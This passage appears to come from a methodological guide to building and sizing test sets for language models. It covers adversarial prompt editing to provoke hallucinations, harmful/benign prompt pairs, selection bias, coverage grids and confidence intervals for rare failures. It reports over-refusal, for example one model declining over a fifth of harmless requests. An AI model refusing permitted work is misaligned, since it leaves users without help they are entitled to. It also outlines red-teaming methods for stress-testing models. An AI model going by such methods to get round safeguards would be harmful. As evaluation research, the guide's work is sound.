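2. A judge model scores the answer from 0 (no hallucination) to 100 and explains the score.
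3. An editor model reads the prompt, the answer, the score and the explanation, and rewrites the prompt.
4. The target answers the new version. From the second round of editing, it also sees the judge's comments on its previous answer and an instruction to hallucinate less.

The loop stopped after two consecutive drops in the score, or after five rounds for open models and ten for commercial ones. The prompt that drew the worst answer went into the test set. In the main experiment, the average score rose from 25 to 82 for rewrites meant to elicit unsupported claims, and from 29 to 79 for those meant to elicit misreading or faulty reasoning. More than half of the rise came from rewrites after the first, so paraphrasing each prompt only once would have found much less.

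An editing model can also induce hallucinations by making the prompt a poor test. Its most common edits shortened the source passage or deleted the instruction to say when the passage had no answer. In one case, the original prompt asked about Mississippi's role in a historical source, and the edited version asked the model to elaborate on the state's secession and its position in the Confederacy. A model that replied from general knowledge might give a true and useful answer, but it would still count as a hallucination because the passage did not support it.

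Lee and colleagues therefore audited the prompts. An expert read 50 of them and judged that 43 could still be answered from the passage, but only 35 of those asked for nothing beyond it. Among answers to 219 prompts that passed stricter checks by a model, 89 (41%) contained unsupported claims, compared with 58% of all 1,000 answers in the main experiment. So the fault is real, but careless editing would have made it look more common, even among probes. A builder who uses this method should plan for someone to read the results.

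The edited prompts carry over only loosely to other models. Of the 200 prompts edited against Mistral-7B and tried on five models, 20 drew a score of 80 or more from all five. Given how often each model failed, about 11 would be expected if the failures were unrelated. Lee and colleagues suggest reusing such prompts as a quick first check and running the search again to diagnose a particular model.

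### Matched pairs

Pairs of prompts that differ in one detail help identify what causes a failure. In OpenAI's fairness test, both prompts in a pair make the same request, such as "Write a fairytale", but one user gives a name more common among men, such as Brian, and the other gives a name more common among women, such as Ashley. A grader checks whether the two replies differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes. Because only the name changes, a consistent difference across many pairs must come from the name.

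OpenAI uses more than 600 prompts for this bias test, chosen because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, showed high rates of bias on them. It describes the prompts as ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate bias in typical use. After this division, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.0101 and its predecessor 0.0072, a difference that is not statistically meaningful. Dividing by ten assumes that the prompts are ten times as difficult for every model. That may not be true of a newer model with different biases from GPT-4o-mini, in which case the estimate could be too high or too low.

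Another kind of pair matches a harmful request with a benign one on the same subject. For *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) had experienced testers write 500 requests for help with weapons, political violence or crime, each with a harmless counterpart. In one pair, the benign request is for an account of a famous 1950 robbery in Boston, and the harmful one is for a modern retelling that explains how the thieves defeat today's security.

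For each harmful request, the testers also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a reply gives real help to a wrongdoer. Three models answer these questions, and the risk score is the percentage that get a majority of yes votes, averaged over all the requests. These are some of the results for models of 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Risk score on harmful requests | Benign requests refused |
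|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8% |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the safest of 26 models on the harmful requests, but it also refused more than one in five of the harmless ones, a higher rate than any other model. A test set with only harmful requests would give a perfect risk score to a model that refused everything, even though that model would be useless.

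These pairs are less closely matched than the ones with swapped names, because the harmful version often differs from the benign one in length, style and detail as well as intent. A pair can therefore show that a model treats the two versions differently, but not which difference causes this. To test whether a model reacts to alarming words, a tester needs benign prompts that contain them, such as the programmer's question about how to "kill" Python threads that Knight and colleagues mention.

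### What selection does to the score

Before chatbots were common, researchers debated whether to choose test items because models fail them. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) argued for this approach. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and existing test sets for it had become too easy. Paid annotators tried to write examples that would fool a model but that another person would get right. They worked in three rounds, against more robust models each time, and were good at finding weaknesses even though they weren't experts.

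Bowman and Dahl replied that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. A model can top such a test by making fewer errors than the model used to select the examples, or by making different ones. Suppose a tester builds a set from the failures of a model that is bad at medicine doses and good at dates. A second model that is good at doses and very bad at dates will score well, because the set contains almost no questions about dates.

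In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen, Bowman and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm that discards the examples a chosen model finds easy. They ran it with each of 18 models on four existing test sets, then tested all 18 on the remaining examples. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. The scores were so close together that a few examples could change the ranking, and the ranking also depended on the model used for filtering. Scores fell much further for a model that shared its pretrained base with the filtering model.

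Those were small models trained for one task each, so the sizes may differ for other models. The penalty also doesn't always appear. The prompts that Lee and colleagues edited against Mistral-7B led to a severe score for it 107 times out of 200, slightly fewer than for the four models the editor had never seen. A tester who wants to repair one model can ignore the penalty, because the test is meant to find that model's weaknesses, but the penalty matters when someone uses the same set to rank models.

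Selecting prompts against several models reduces the unfairness. Knight and colleagues developed about a fifth of their prompts against models from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the last fifth against models from other developers. They then tested five open-weight models they hadn't used in the selection. These scored in much the same range as the others, which is mildly reassuring. DeepSeek-R1 got the worst score of all even though it wasn't a target, so selection can't explain that result. But this check doesn't measure how the targeted models would have scored on prompts developed without using them.

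Chance creates a different problem, because models do not give the same answer every time. If 500 of 10,000 prompts make a model fail half the time and the other 9,500 make it fail 2% of the time, the model will fail on about 440 prompts in one run, 250 from the hard group and 190 from the rest. If the tester keeps those 440 and runs the same model on them again, the model will fail on only about 129, or 29%. A developer who had adjusted the model between runs might well credit the adjustment for the drop, even if it had no effect.

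The filter in *Humanity's First Exam* gave five models four tries each, or 20 chances to fail a question. A question that every model answers correctly 97% of the time would get through that filter 46% of the time. This probably helps explain why the best models scored so highly on a set selected for failures, although models may also have improved since the selection in May and June 2026. Lee and colleagues' loop can have the same effect because it keeps the worst answer from several rounds. In their main experiment, 76% of the kept answers scored at least 80, compared with 107 out of 200 (54%) for Mistral-7B in the transfer test. Some of that difference may be luck that did not repeat.

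The remedy takes little extra work. The tester runs each candidate prompt several times before accepting it, discards those answers, and scores every model, including the old one, on fresh answers.

Selecting prompts that a model fails also selects prompts that were graded incorrectly. If a model is wrong on 2% of prompts and the answer key is wrong on 1%, about a third of the recorded failures will be errors in the key. Some items have no single right answer. Bowman and Dahl give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies that Ed ate a sandwich. Most Americans would say it doesn't, but some regulators have said it does. Phang and colleagues found that their filtered sets contained a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed. Someone should therefore check each failure before it becomes a permanent test.

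Probes for known faults miss new ones because a set built from one model's failures has few prompts on the things that model did well, which its successor may do worse. OpenAI found a change of this kind with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. GPT-5.4 scored close to GPT-5.2 overall (62.6% against 63.3%) but asked users for missing information much less often. If OpenAI had tested only on cases that GPT-5.2 handled badly, it might have had few conversations in which this change mattered. Test builders can guard against missing such changes by keeping some prompts that the old model passed and running a realistic set alongside the probes.

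### How far safety prompts lie from ordinary ones

Many safety tests rely on two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400). Kaur compared them with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M using two measures of similarity, one based on the distinctive words that texts share and the other on a neural network that places texts of similar meaning close together. On these measures, average similarity was 0.18 and 0.19 within the benchmarks, but 0.057 and 0.055 between the benchmarks and the user queries.

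Some of this gap is unavoidable, since prompts on one theme will resemble each other more than they resemble a mixture of homework, code and recipes. The gap confirms that failure rates on these benchmarks are a poor guide to everyday use, but it isn't evidence that the prompts are bad probes. Kaur points out that real deployment also includes deliberate attacks, and that a benchmark could be far from ordinary queries but close to those attacks. Nobody outside the companies can check, because no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist. Kaur thinks building such a collection is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

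The prompts in both collections may not closely resemble real attacks. In *The AI safety illusion*, an article for the data company Labelbox that summarises a paper written with Marc Wetter, Golchin (2026) reports that both contain many near-duplicates and rely heavily on openly incriminating words, which people with something to hide would tend to avoid. A model that has learned to refuse prompts containing those words could do well on both benchmarks and still help someone who asks more discreetly.

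## Laying out a grid of domains, task types and complexity

A test set can hold hundreds of prompts and still test only a few things, as the near-duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench suggest. A coverage grid makes such repetition easier to see. It is a table that crosses two or more properties of prompts, such as the subject and the kind of help the user wants. Each property is a dimension, and each combination of values is a cell. To build a grid, the tester chooses the dimensions, defines their values, removes combinations that cannot occur, labels the prompts already collected, counts the prompts in each cell and fills the gaps.

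The grid that Goldfarb and colleagues use for Forum AI's tests of political news has three dimensions:

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Domain | Government and politics; economic policy; social policy; environment and energy; technology and society; foreign policy and security; transnational issues; conflict and war; global economy |
| Task type | Informational queries; perspective role-play; policy deliverables; charged framings |
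| Complexity | Factual; interpretive; analytical; normative; strategic |

Nine domains, four task types and five levels of complexity make 180 cells. Forum AI can also add domains and task types for a particular customer. Asking how many senators each state has is a factual, informational query about government and politics. Asking the model to play a union leader who argues that the minimum wage should rise is a normative role-play request about economic policy.

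### Choosing dimensions and defining their values

A dimension is useful if a model might do well at one value and badly at another. CheckList, an early grid for testing language software that Ribeiro, Wu, Guestrin and Singh published in 2020, crosses linguistic capabilities, such as handling negation or names, with three types of test. The first type checks simple cases that any working model should get right. The second makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as swapping one city for another in a passenger's complaint about an airline. The third makes a change that should push the answer in a known direction. In a small user study, people using CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

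HELM, a 2022 Stanford project, used a much broader grid. It described each test scenario by task, language and domain, meaning the kind of text, who produced it and when. It also measured qualities besides accuracy, including fairness and toxicity. Laying out the scenarios this way showed how incomplete earlier testing was. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios.

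Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* that grids of tasks and scenarios don't explain failures. A model that fails a reasoning task may have reasoned badly, or it may have lost track of information earlier in the prompt. They propose organising tests around 14 cognitive capabilities instead, including memory, reasoning and moral reasoning. That could help a developer diagnose a fault. But subject and task type are more practical for a test set that also has to represent real use, because a labeller can usually identify them from the prompt and apply the same labels to production traffic.

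Each extra dimension multiplies the number of cells. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight features with five values each, which make more than 390,000 combinations. At five seconds per test, running them all would take over 20 days. Forum AI also labels each prompt as historical or current, since models are most likely to invent things while the facts are still changing. Crossing that label with the other three would double the grid to 360 cells.

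The values need definitions that different people apply in the same way. Fang and colleagues say annotators must be able to identify a category, tell it from its neighbours and apply it consistently. Some of Forum AI's categories look hard to separate by name alone. A question about tariffs could fall under "economic policy" or "the global economy", and one about arming an ally could fall under "foreign policy" or "conflict and war". "Charged framings" overlaps with every other task type, because it describes the wording of a request and the others describe what the user wants. For example, a user can use charged language to ask for a policy memo.

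A builder can settle such cases with a written rule, for example that a tariff question counts as global economy only if it concerns countries other than the user's own. Wording, either charged or uncharged, could also become a dimension. The news grid would then have nine domains, three task types, two wordings and five levels of complexity, or 270 cells.

Another option is to give a prompt several labels. Fang and colleagues do this, and say their capabilities are not meant to be mutually exclusive. But if a tariff question counts under both economic headings, the cell totals add up to more than the number of prompts in the set, and one prompt looks like two pieces of evidence. To avoid this, each prompt can have one main label for counting and any number of secondary labels for searching.

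Before labelling the whole set, two people should label the same sample separately and compare their labels. Goldfarb and colleagues do this for grading answers and measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They aim for at least 0.67. Two experts reached 0.83 when sorting cited sources into six types, but only 0.65 when sorting answers into three kinds of political lean, so clear boundaries probably matter more than a small number of categories. When experts keep disagreeing, Goldfarb and colleagues revise the definition, and a test set builder can do the same with grid labels.

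### Striking out cells and filling the gaps

Some combinations make no sense. Sorokin and colleagues tested an in-car assistant that recommends places to visit, and their software generated requests from features such as venue type and food type. A driver looking for a repair shop doesn't specify a cuisine, so a rule removes the food type from such requests. Excluding invalid combinations may remove only a few. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which 34 of 36 combinations are valid.

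In the news grid, a builder might decide that a policy memo always takes more than recalling a fact. That would rule out factual policy deliverables in all nine domains and leave 171 cells. The builder should remove only combinations that cannot sensibly occur and keep rare ones, such as asking a model to play a Roman senator and say who commands the army. If the builder deletes a cell because no prompt for it has turned up, the grid will look complete despite the gap.

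The next job is to label the prompts already collected and count them. Goldfarb and colleagues draw on three sources:

- Real prompts come from forums and social media, with little editing.
- Expert prompts cover situations that users rarely raise, including hostile framings, edge cases and particular kinds of bias.
- Synthetic prompts, which a model or a template can produce in bulk, fill the remaining gaps and supply companions for controlled comparisons.

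There are good reasons for builders to use the sources in this order, though Goldfarb and colleagues do not say they must. Real prompts come first because they show which cells users fill by themselves. Experts can then judge which of the empty cells matter. Synthetic prompts are the cheapest to make, but they can lack the variety and messiness of real ones, so they are best kept for what the other sources cannot supply. One example is a companion prompt, because few real messages come in closely matched pairs. If a forum user asks why the left wants open borders, a synthetic companion can ask in the same tone why the right wants to shut everyone out.

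Each prompt should also have a source label. Suppose the charged prompts all come from forums and the role-play prompts are all synthetic. If the model fails more often on charged prompts, the cause could be the charged wording, or forum users may write less clearly than the generator. Including a few prompts from each source in both groups would help separate the two explanations.

Goldfarb and colleagues do not publish the number of prompts in each cell, so outsiders cannot tell how evenly Forum AI fills its grid or which cells it leaves empty.

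### What 500 prompts can cover

Suppose a builder has 500 prompts, about as many as OpenAI wrote for its grid of topics and slants. A grid of 180 cells would then average fewer than three prompts per cell. If each prompt were equally likely to land in any cell, about 11 cells would still be empty by chance, and real prompts cluster far more than that, so even more cells would be empty. Three prompts are also too few to show how well a model handles a cell. A model that fails 60% of the time would still answer all three correctly about one time in sixteen.

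The totals for each value are far more informative than single cells. If 500 prompts are spread evenly across the grid, each task type gets 125, each level of complexity gets 100 and each domain gets about 56. A combination of two values, such as charged and normative, gets about 25. The builder can therefore use single cells to plan the test set but should report results for rows, columns and perhaps pairs.

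If the aim is only to touch every cell once, 180 prompts are enough. Software testers have a cheaper method, which covers every pair of values without covering every full combination. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), in *Combinatorial Software Testing*, explain it with a program that must work on Windows or Linux, with an Intel or AMD processor and with either of two internet protocols. There are eight combinations, but these four tests include every pair:

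| Operating system | Processor | Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Intel | IPv4 |
| Windows | AMD | IPv6 |
| Linux | Intel | IPv6 |
| Linux | AMD | IPv4 |

The saving grows quickly with size. A factory system with 20 controls and ten settings for each has $10^{20}$ combinations, but 180 carefully chosen tests cover every pair of settings.

The same approach covers every pair in the news grid with 45 prompts. The builder writes one prompt for each combination of domain and complexity and rotates through the task types. In the table below, "Info" means an informational query, "Role" means role-play, "Memo" means a policy deliverable and "Charged" means a charged framing.

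| Domain | Factual | Interpretive | Analytical | Normative | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and politics | Info | Role | Memo | Charged | Info |
| Economic policy | Role | Memo | Charged | Info | Role |
| Social policy | Memo | Charged | Info | Role | Memo |
| Environment and energy | Charged | Info | Role | Memo | Charged |
| Technology and society | Info | Role | Memo | Charged | Info |
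| Foreign policy and security | Role | Memo | Charged | Info | Role |
| Transnational issues | Memo | Charged | Info | Role | Memo |
| Conflict and war | Charged | Info | Role | Memo | Charged |
| Global economy | Info | Role | Memo | Charged | Info |

If $d$ numbers the domains from 0 to 8, $c$ the levels of complexity from 0 to 4 and $t$ the task types from 0 to 3, the rule is

$$t = (d + c) \bmod 4,$$

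which means adding $d$ and $c$, dividing by 4 and keeping the remainder. Every domain meets every level of complexity because each of the 45 positions holds a prompt. Every row and every column contains all four task types, so each domain and each level of complexity also meets every task type. Together that makes 45 + 36 + 20 = 101 pairs. No smaller set could cover them, since there are 45 pairs of domain and complexity and each prompt contains only one.

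This plan can still work if the builder strikes out some cells. If the builder rules out factual memos, for example, they only have to change the first entries for social policy and transnational issues. Both rows have another memo in the last column, so the 45 prompts still cover the 100 pairs that remain. Adding Forum AI's label for historical events and current debates brings the grid to 360 cells, but the same 45 prompts can still cover every pair if the label alternates along each row. The first four rows and the last start with "historical", and the other four start with "current".

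A builder can extend an existing test set instead of starting again. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, recommend measuring how many valid combinations the existing tests cover and then adding tests for the rest. They measured a set of more than 7,000 spacecraft software tests that engineers had written without planning to cover combinations. For 82% of the pairs of variables, the tests already included every combination of values. A collection of real prompts may cover fewer combinations, because users return to the same few kinds of request.

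### What pairwise coverage misses

The 45 prompts leave 135 of the 180 cells empty. For instance, no prompt is a charged, normative question about war, such as a demand that the model admit a particular invasion was a crime. The set includes charged questions about war, normative questions about war, and charged normative questions on other subjects, but it would miss a fault that appears only when a prompt combines all three properties.

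For ordinary software, such faults are a minority. *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites studies in which pairwise tests could find between 50% and 97% of faults. In one web server, single values caused about 40% of the failures and pairs of values another 30%, and combinations of three or fewer values caused almost 90%. Rarer faults can still matter. In 15 years of medical device recalls, researchers found an error that needed four conditions at once, including a charged battery and exactly 31 days elapsed.

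These percentages may not carry over to language models, because ordinary software usually fails every time the triggering values occur together, while a model may fail on only some of the prompts in a cell. Suppose a model fails on 10% of charged, normative prompts. The table above contains three of them, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 27%. *Combinatorial Software Testing* counts a pair as covered after one test, which is reasonable for a processor and an operating system but not for two properties of a prompt. Pairwise coverage is a sensible minimum for variety, but estimating how often a model fails takes many more prompts.

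*TestifAI* (2026) raises a related objection to how researchers have used the method on neural networks. The method gives the networks varied inputs but doesn't model how two properties interact. If the model fails on the one charged, factual question about war, the builder cannot tell whether the charge, the subject or the combination caused the failure. Matched prompts that change one property at a time are better for finding the cause. Kuhn and colleagues describe a simple version, in which the tester starts from one base case, perhaps the most common in use, and changes each property in turn. On the news grid this takes 16 prompts but covers only 33 of the 101 pairs.

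### Filling cells equally, by use or by risk

Many published grids give every category equal weight. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that crosses 12 hazards, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy, with two kinds of user. The "naive" user asks directly for something harmful, and the "knowledgeable" user adds a misleading excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. The official set has 1,000 prompts per hazard, and MLCommons told its suppliers to split them evenly between the two kinds of user, or about 500 per cell. The benchmark has since grown, and MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists 59,624 test prompts across the AILuminate family, still with 12 hazards. *ASTRAL* (2025) aims for a similar balance across safety categories, writing styles and persuasion techniques.

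Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts across nine task types and 150 topics, which is consistent with one pair for each combination. The two prompts in a pair make the same kind of request from opposing political sides. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* chose the topics by dividing 60 broad categories, such as education policy and abortion. Each task type then has about 150 pairs, enough for a useful comparison, but each topic has only about nine.

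Anthropic weights all the pairs equally, but notes that an ideal evaluation might weight topics by public opinion or some other measure of importance. The weighting can change the result considerably. Suppose a model fails on 12% of charged prompts and 2% of all others. Its overall failure rate would be 4.5% on a test set where a quarter of the prompts are charged, but 2.2% in real use if only 2% of users' prompts are.

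Sampling prompts in proportion to real use makes the average score reflect that use, but it leaves many cells of the grid empty. If 2% of a 500-prompt set is charged, its ten charged prompts would leave at least 35 of the 45 charged cells empty. Most of the set would also be common requests that the model may already handle well.

A third option is to allocate prompts by risk. If a model gives the wrong deadline for registering to vote, someone may lose their vote, while a clumsy summary of monetary policy does little harm. A builder might therefore include far more prompts on election procedure than an equal split or a split by usage would give. *AILuminate* also allows for differences between products by classing sexual content and specialized advice as contextual hazards, which a tester can leave out where they are harmless. The test sets for a fiction app for adults and a homework helper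 therefore need not fill the same cells.

A workable rule is to set a minimum first, either one prompt per feasible cell or one per pair of categories, and then divide the remaining prompts according to real-world use, with extra prompts where failure would do the most harm. The builder should record the share of prompts given to each category, since anyone who later estimates failures in ordinary use will need it.

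Multiplying each category's share by the total number of prompts rarely gives whole numbers. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) rounds each result down and gives the leftover prompts to the categories with the largest fractional parts. With 20 prompts and shares of 57%, 24%, 13% and 6%, the exact numbers are 11.4, 4.8, 2.6 and 1.2. Rounding down uses 18 prompts, and the other two go to the categories with 4.8 and 2.6, giving 11, 5, 3 and 1. For the part of the set that contains unanswerable questions, *CoverSynth* does this separately for each dimension, which avoids listing the whole grid. The software then has to find prompts that fit all the targets at once, which is not always possible.

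*CoverSynth* also offers a way to measure the result. It generates questions for testing systems that search a company's documents, and its grid crosses eight kinds of question, such as looking up a fact or comparing two things, with whether the answer needs several files and whether it takes several dependent steps. If $p_i$ is the share of prompts in cell $i$ and $N$ is the number of feasible cells, the score is

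$$-\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log N}.$$

The score equals 1 when all feasible cells have the same number of prompts and 0 when one cell has them all. With four cells, a split of 70, 10, 10 and 10 scores 0.68, and a split of 97, 1, 1 and 1 scores 0.12. Because the formula uses cells, it also detects gaps that don't show up in the totals. Suppose a set has equal numbers of charged and neutral prompts, and equal numbers about war and taxes, but all the charged prompts are about war and all the neutral ones are about taxes. The totals are balanced, but half the cells are empty and the score is 0.5.

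On five document collections, sets made with CoverSynth scored 0.77 to 0.91, while the existing sets used for comparison scored 0.35 to 0.70. Some of that advantage arises because Sharma and colleagues designed their generator around the same properties that the score is based on. The score also rewards filling cells equally, so a set that accurately reflects uneven use would score low. It can be fairly high even when most cells are empty, as with the 45 prompts in the table above, which would score 0.73. A builder should therefore report the number of empty feasible cells alongside the score. Sharma and colleagues similarly report gaps in subject matter. The existing sets had no questions on 31% to 59% of the topic clusters in the documents, while the CoverSynth sets missed at most 18%.

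Even coverage is also an inefficient way to find failures. Sorokin and colleagues start with random combinations of features, keep those that produce the worst answers, and mix and alter them to create new tests. This found 2.5 times as many failures on average as the methods they compared it with, which included ASTRAL. This kind of search is probably a better use of a limited budget for writing targeted probes. But it puts many tests in some cells and few or none in others, so a builder who also wants to compare categories needs a separate, balanced set.

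### Failures outside the grid

A grid cell can contain many prompts but little variety. Fang and colleagues sorted 15,934 research papers on language models by the capabilities they studied. In 10 of the 14 capabilities, at least 90% of the papers involved the same subskill. A test set could have a similar problem if every charged question about war concerned the same war. Reading the prompts in a few cells is a quick way to check for this.

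An answer can go wrong in ways the prompt's label doesn't cover. For example, a request about fraud may draw a reply that insults an ethnic group, and a grader who looked only for help with fraud would miss the insult. Ghosh and colleagues handle this by having annotators mark a reply as unacceptable if it breaks the rules for any hazard, not only the one the prompt was meant to test.

Even when a grid includes the right subject, graders may not check for the failure that matters. AILuminate covers medical advice, but for specialized advice its annotators check only whether the reply contains a disclaimer or declines to advise, not whether it is accurate. A reply that gave a parent a dangerous dose of paracetamol for a toddler and added "consult a doctor" could pass. MLCommons is open about this rule and did not design the benchmark to measure medical accuracy, but someone who saw "health"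 in the list of categories could easily assume that the benchmark measures it.

Test sets sometimes leave out a whole dimension. Two of the sets that Sharma and colleagues examined contained only questions that the documents could answer, so they could not reveal whether a system invents an answer when there is none, however many subjects they covered. Sharma and colleagues added questions with false premises, missing details and ambiguous references, and found that the systems they tested had trouble recognising underspecified and ambiguous requests. Test sets also often leave out variation in the number of turns. Anthropic's political test and AILuminate both grade a single reply to a single prompt.

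No one can list every dimension in advance. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, uses a prepared test set to catch known kinds of failure before release and monitoring of live use to find those that nobody anticipated. The builder can also look for unexpected patterns before release by comparing failures from different cells. If a dozen failures on taxes, wars and elections all involve a miscalculated date, the builder should add a label for dates and apply it to all the prompts, including those the model passed.

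## How many high-risk prompts are enough

A coverage grid shows which categories of high-risk prompt a test set needs. The number of prompts each category needs depends on what the tester wants to claim. For parents' questions about medicine doses, for instance, the tester might want a good chance of catching a failure, an estimate of how often failures occur, or evidence that a new model fails less often than the old one. The table shows roughly how many prompts each aim requires.

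| Aim | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 1% | Failure rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| See at least one failure, with 95% probability | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| Estimate the rate to within 30% of its value | 384 | 4,230 | 42,600 |
| Detect that a second model fails half as often, with 80% probability | 435 per model | 4,670 per model | 47,000 per model |

If failures are ten times rarer, a test set needs about ten times as many prompts. At any given failure rate, comparing two models takes about 15 times as many prompts per model as catching one failure.

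These figures assume that the prompts are unrelated random draws from the category and that the grader is always right. Similar prompts and grading mistakes both weaken the evidence. The figures also apply to the failure rate across the whole category, including untested prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US government's measurement agency, calls performance on this wider population "generalized accuracy" and the score on the test set itself "benchmark accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For dosing questions, the category-wide failure rate matters more because few parents will send a prompt from the test set.

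### What a clean run rules out

If a model fails on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance that it gets through $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound after a clean run is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand about interpreting a trial in which nothing went wrong.

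| Prompts with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 1 in 21 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 1 in 134 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 1 in 174 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1 in 701 |

A model that answers 60 dosing questions without a mistake could still be giving a wrong answer to one parent in 21.

Solving the same equation for $n$ gives the number of prompts needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$. This is 299 prompts at a failure rate $p$ of 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%.

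A test that allows no failures can reject good models. Suppose the tester wants to show that the failure rate is below 1%. A model that fails on 0.5% of prompts meets that standard, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 prompts without a failure. The tester can allow a few failures by running more prompts. In each row below, a model that fails 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing.

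| Prompts | Failures allowed | Chance that a model failing 0.5% of the time passes | Chance that a model failing 0.1% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% | 97% |
| 773 | 3 | 46% | 99% |

The tester has to choose a row before the run. If the tester starts with 299 prompts, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473, a model that fails on 1% of prompts has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

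### Error bars when failures are few

Most runs produce a few failures, and the tester then needs an interval around the observed failure rate, $\hat p$. The usual interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of $\hat p$, where the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ and $n$ is the number of prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended this method for language model tests, most of which reported no error bars. The method relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve.

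*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that many specialised test sets are too small for this method. The method is most visibly wrong when there are no failures, because the standard error is then zero and the interval has no width. The table compares it with three alternatives for a run of 60 prompts.

| 95% interval | No failures in 60 | One failure in 60 |
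|---|---|---|
| Standard error method | 0% to 0% | −1.6% to 4.9% |
| Wilson | 0% to 6.0% | 0.3% to 8.9% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 6.0% | 0.04% to 8.9% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.04% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 8.8% |

The upper limit of the exact interval is the failure rate at which a test would produce the observed number of failures or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which it would produce that number or more only 2.5% of the time. For a run with no failures, the exact upper limit is 6.0% here but 4.9% in the earlier table, because the two-sided interval splits the 5% risk of error between its two limits, while the earlier one-sided bound assigns all of it to the upper limit. The one-sided bound suits a claim that failures are rare, and testers should state whether they report a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval.

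Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of tests for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the standard 95% confidence interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average across all levels of accuracy, and the method does far worse when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test of 100 prompts will show no failures 37% of the time, and the interval will then run from zero to zero and exclude the true rate.

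Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals to the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. For high-risk prompts, the extra width does little harm. *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how models adapt to a user's state, reports an exact interval for its safety results. Human raters found 13 failures in 360 cases, a rate of 3.6%, with an interval from 1.9% to 6.1%.

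Below some size, no method helps much. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested methods for sets of fewer than 100 items and built the results into a software package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15. Arawjo also warns against bootstrapping, a popular way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the observed results. If a run has no failures, every resample has none either, so the bootstrap also gives an interval of zero to zero.

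### Estimating the rate

To estimate a failure rate $p$ to within a margin $m$ either way, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

prompts. For a rate of 10% and a margin of three percentage points, this is 384. The standard error method is adequate for planning at this size, since the test should produce about 38 failures.

The same three-point margin would be useless for a failure rate of 1%, because it wouldn't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails 4% of the time. Keeping the estimate equally precise relative to the rate requires a margin of 0.3 points, which takes about 4,230 prompts. Those prompts should produce about 42 failures, nearly the same number as before. Relative precision depends mainly on how many failures the tester sees, so it helps to plan for about 40 failures and work out how many prompts will produce them.

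The tester has to guess the rate in advance to use the formula. The guess can come from a small pilot, though a pilot of 60 prompts with no failures is consistent with any rate from zero to 4.9%. If the rate is far below the guess, the run will still give a useful upper bound.

### Comparing two models

To compare two models, the tester chooses the difference worth detecting, the acceptable risk of a false alarm and the power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The convention is a 5% risk of a false alarm, in either direction, and 80% power. If the models fail at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with average $\bar p$, and each answers its own random sample, the number of prompts per model is

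$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

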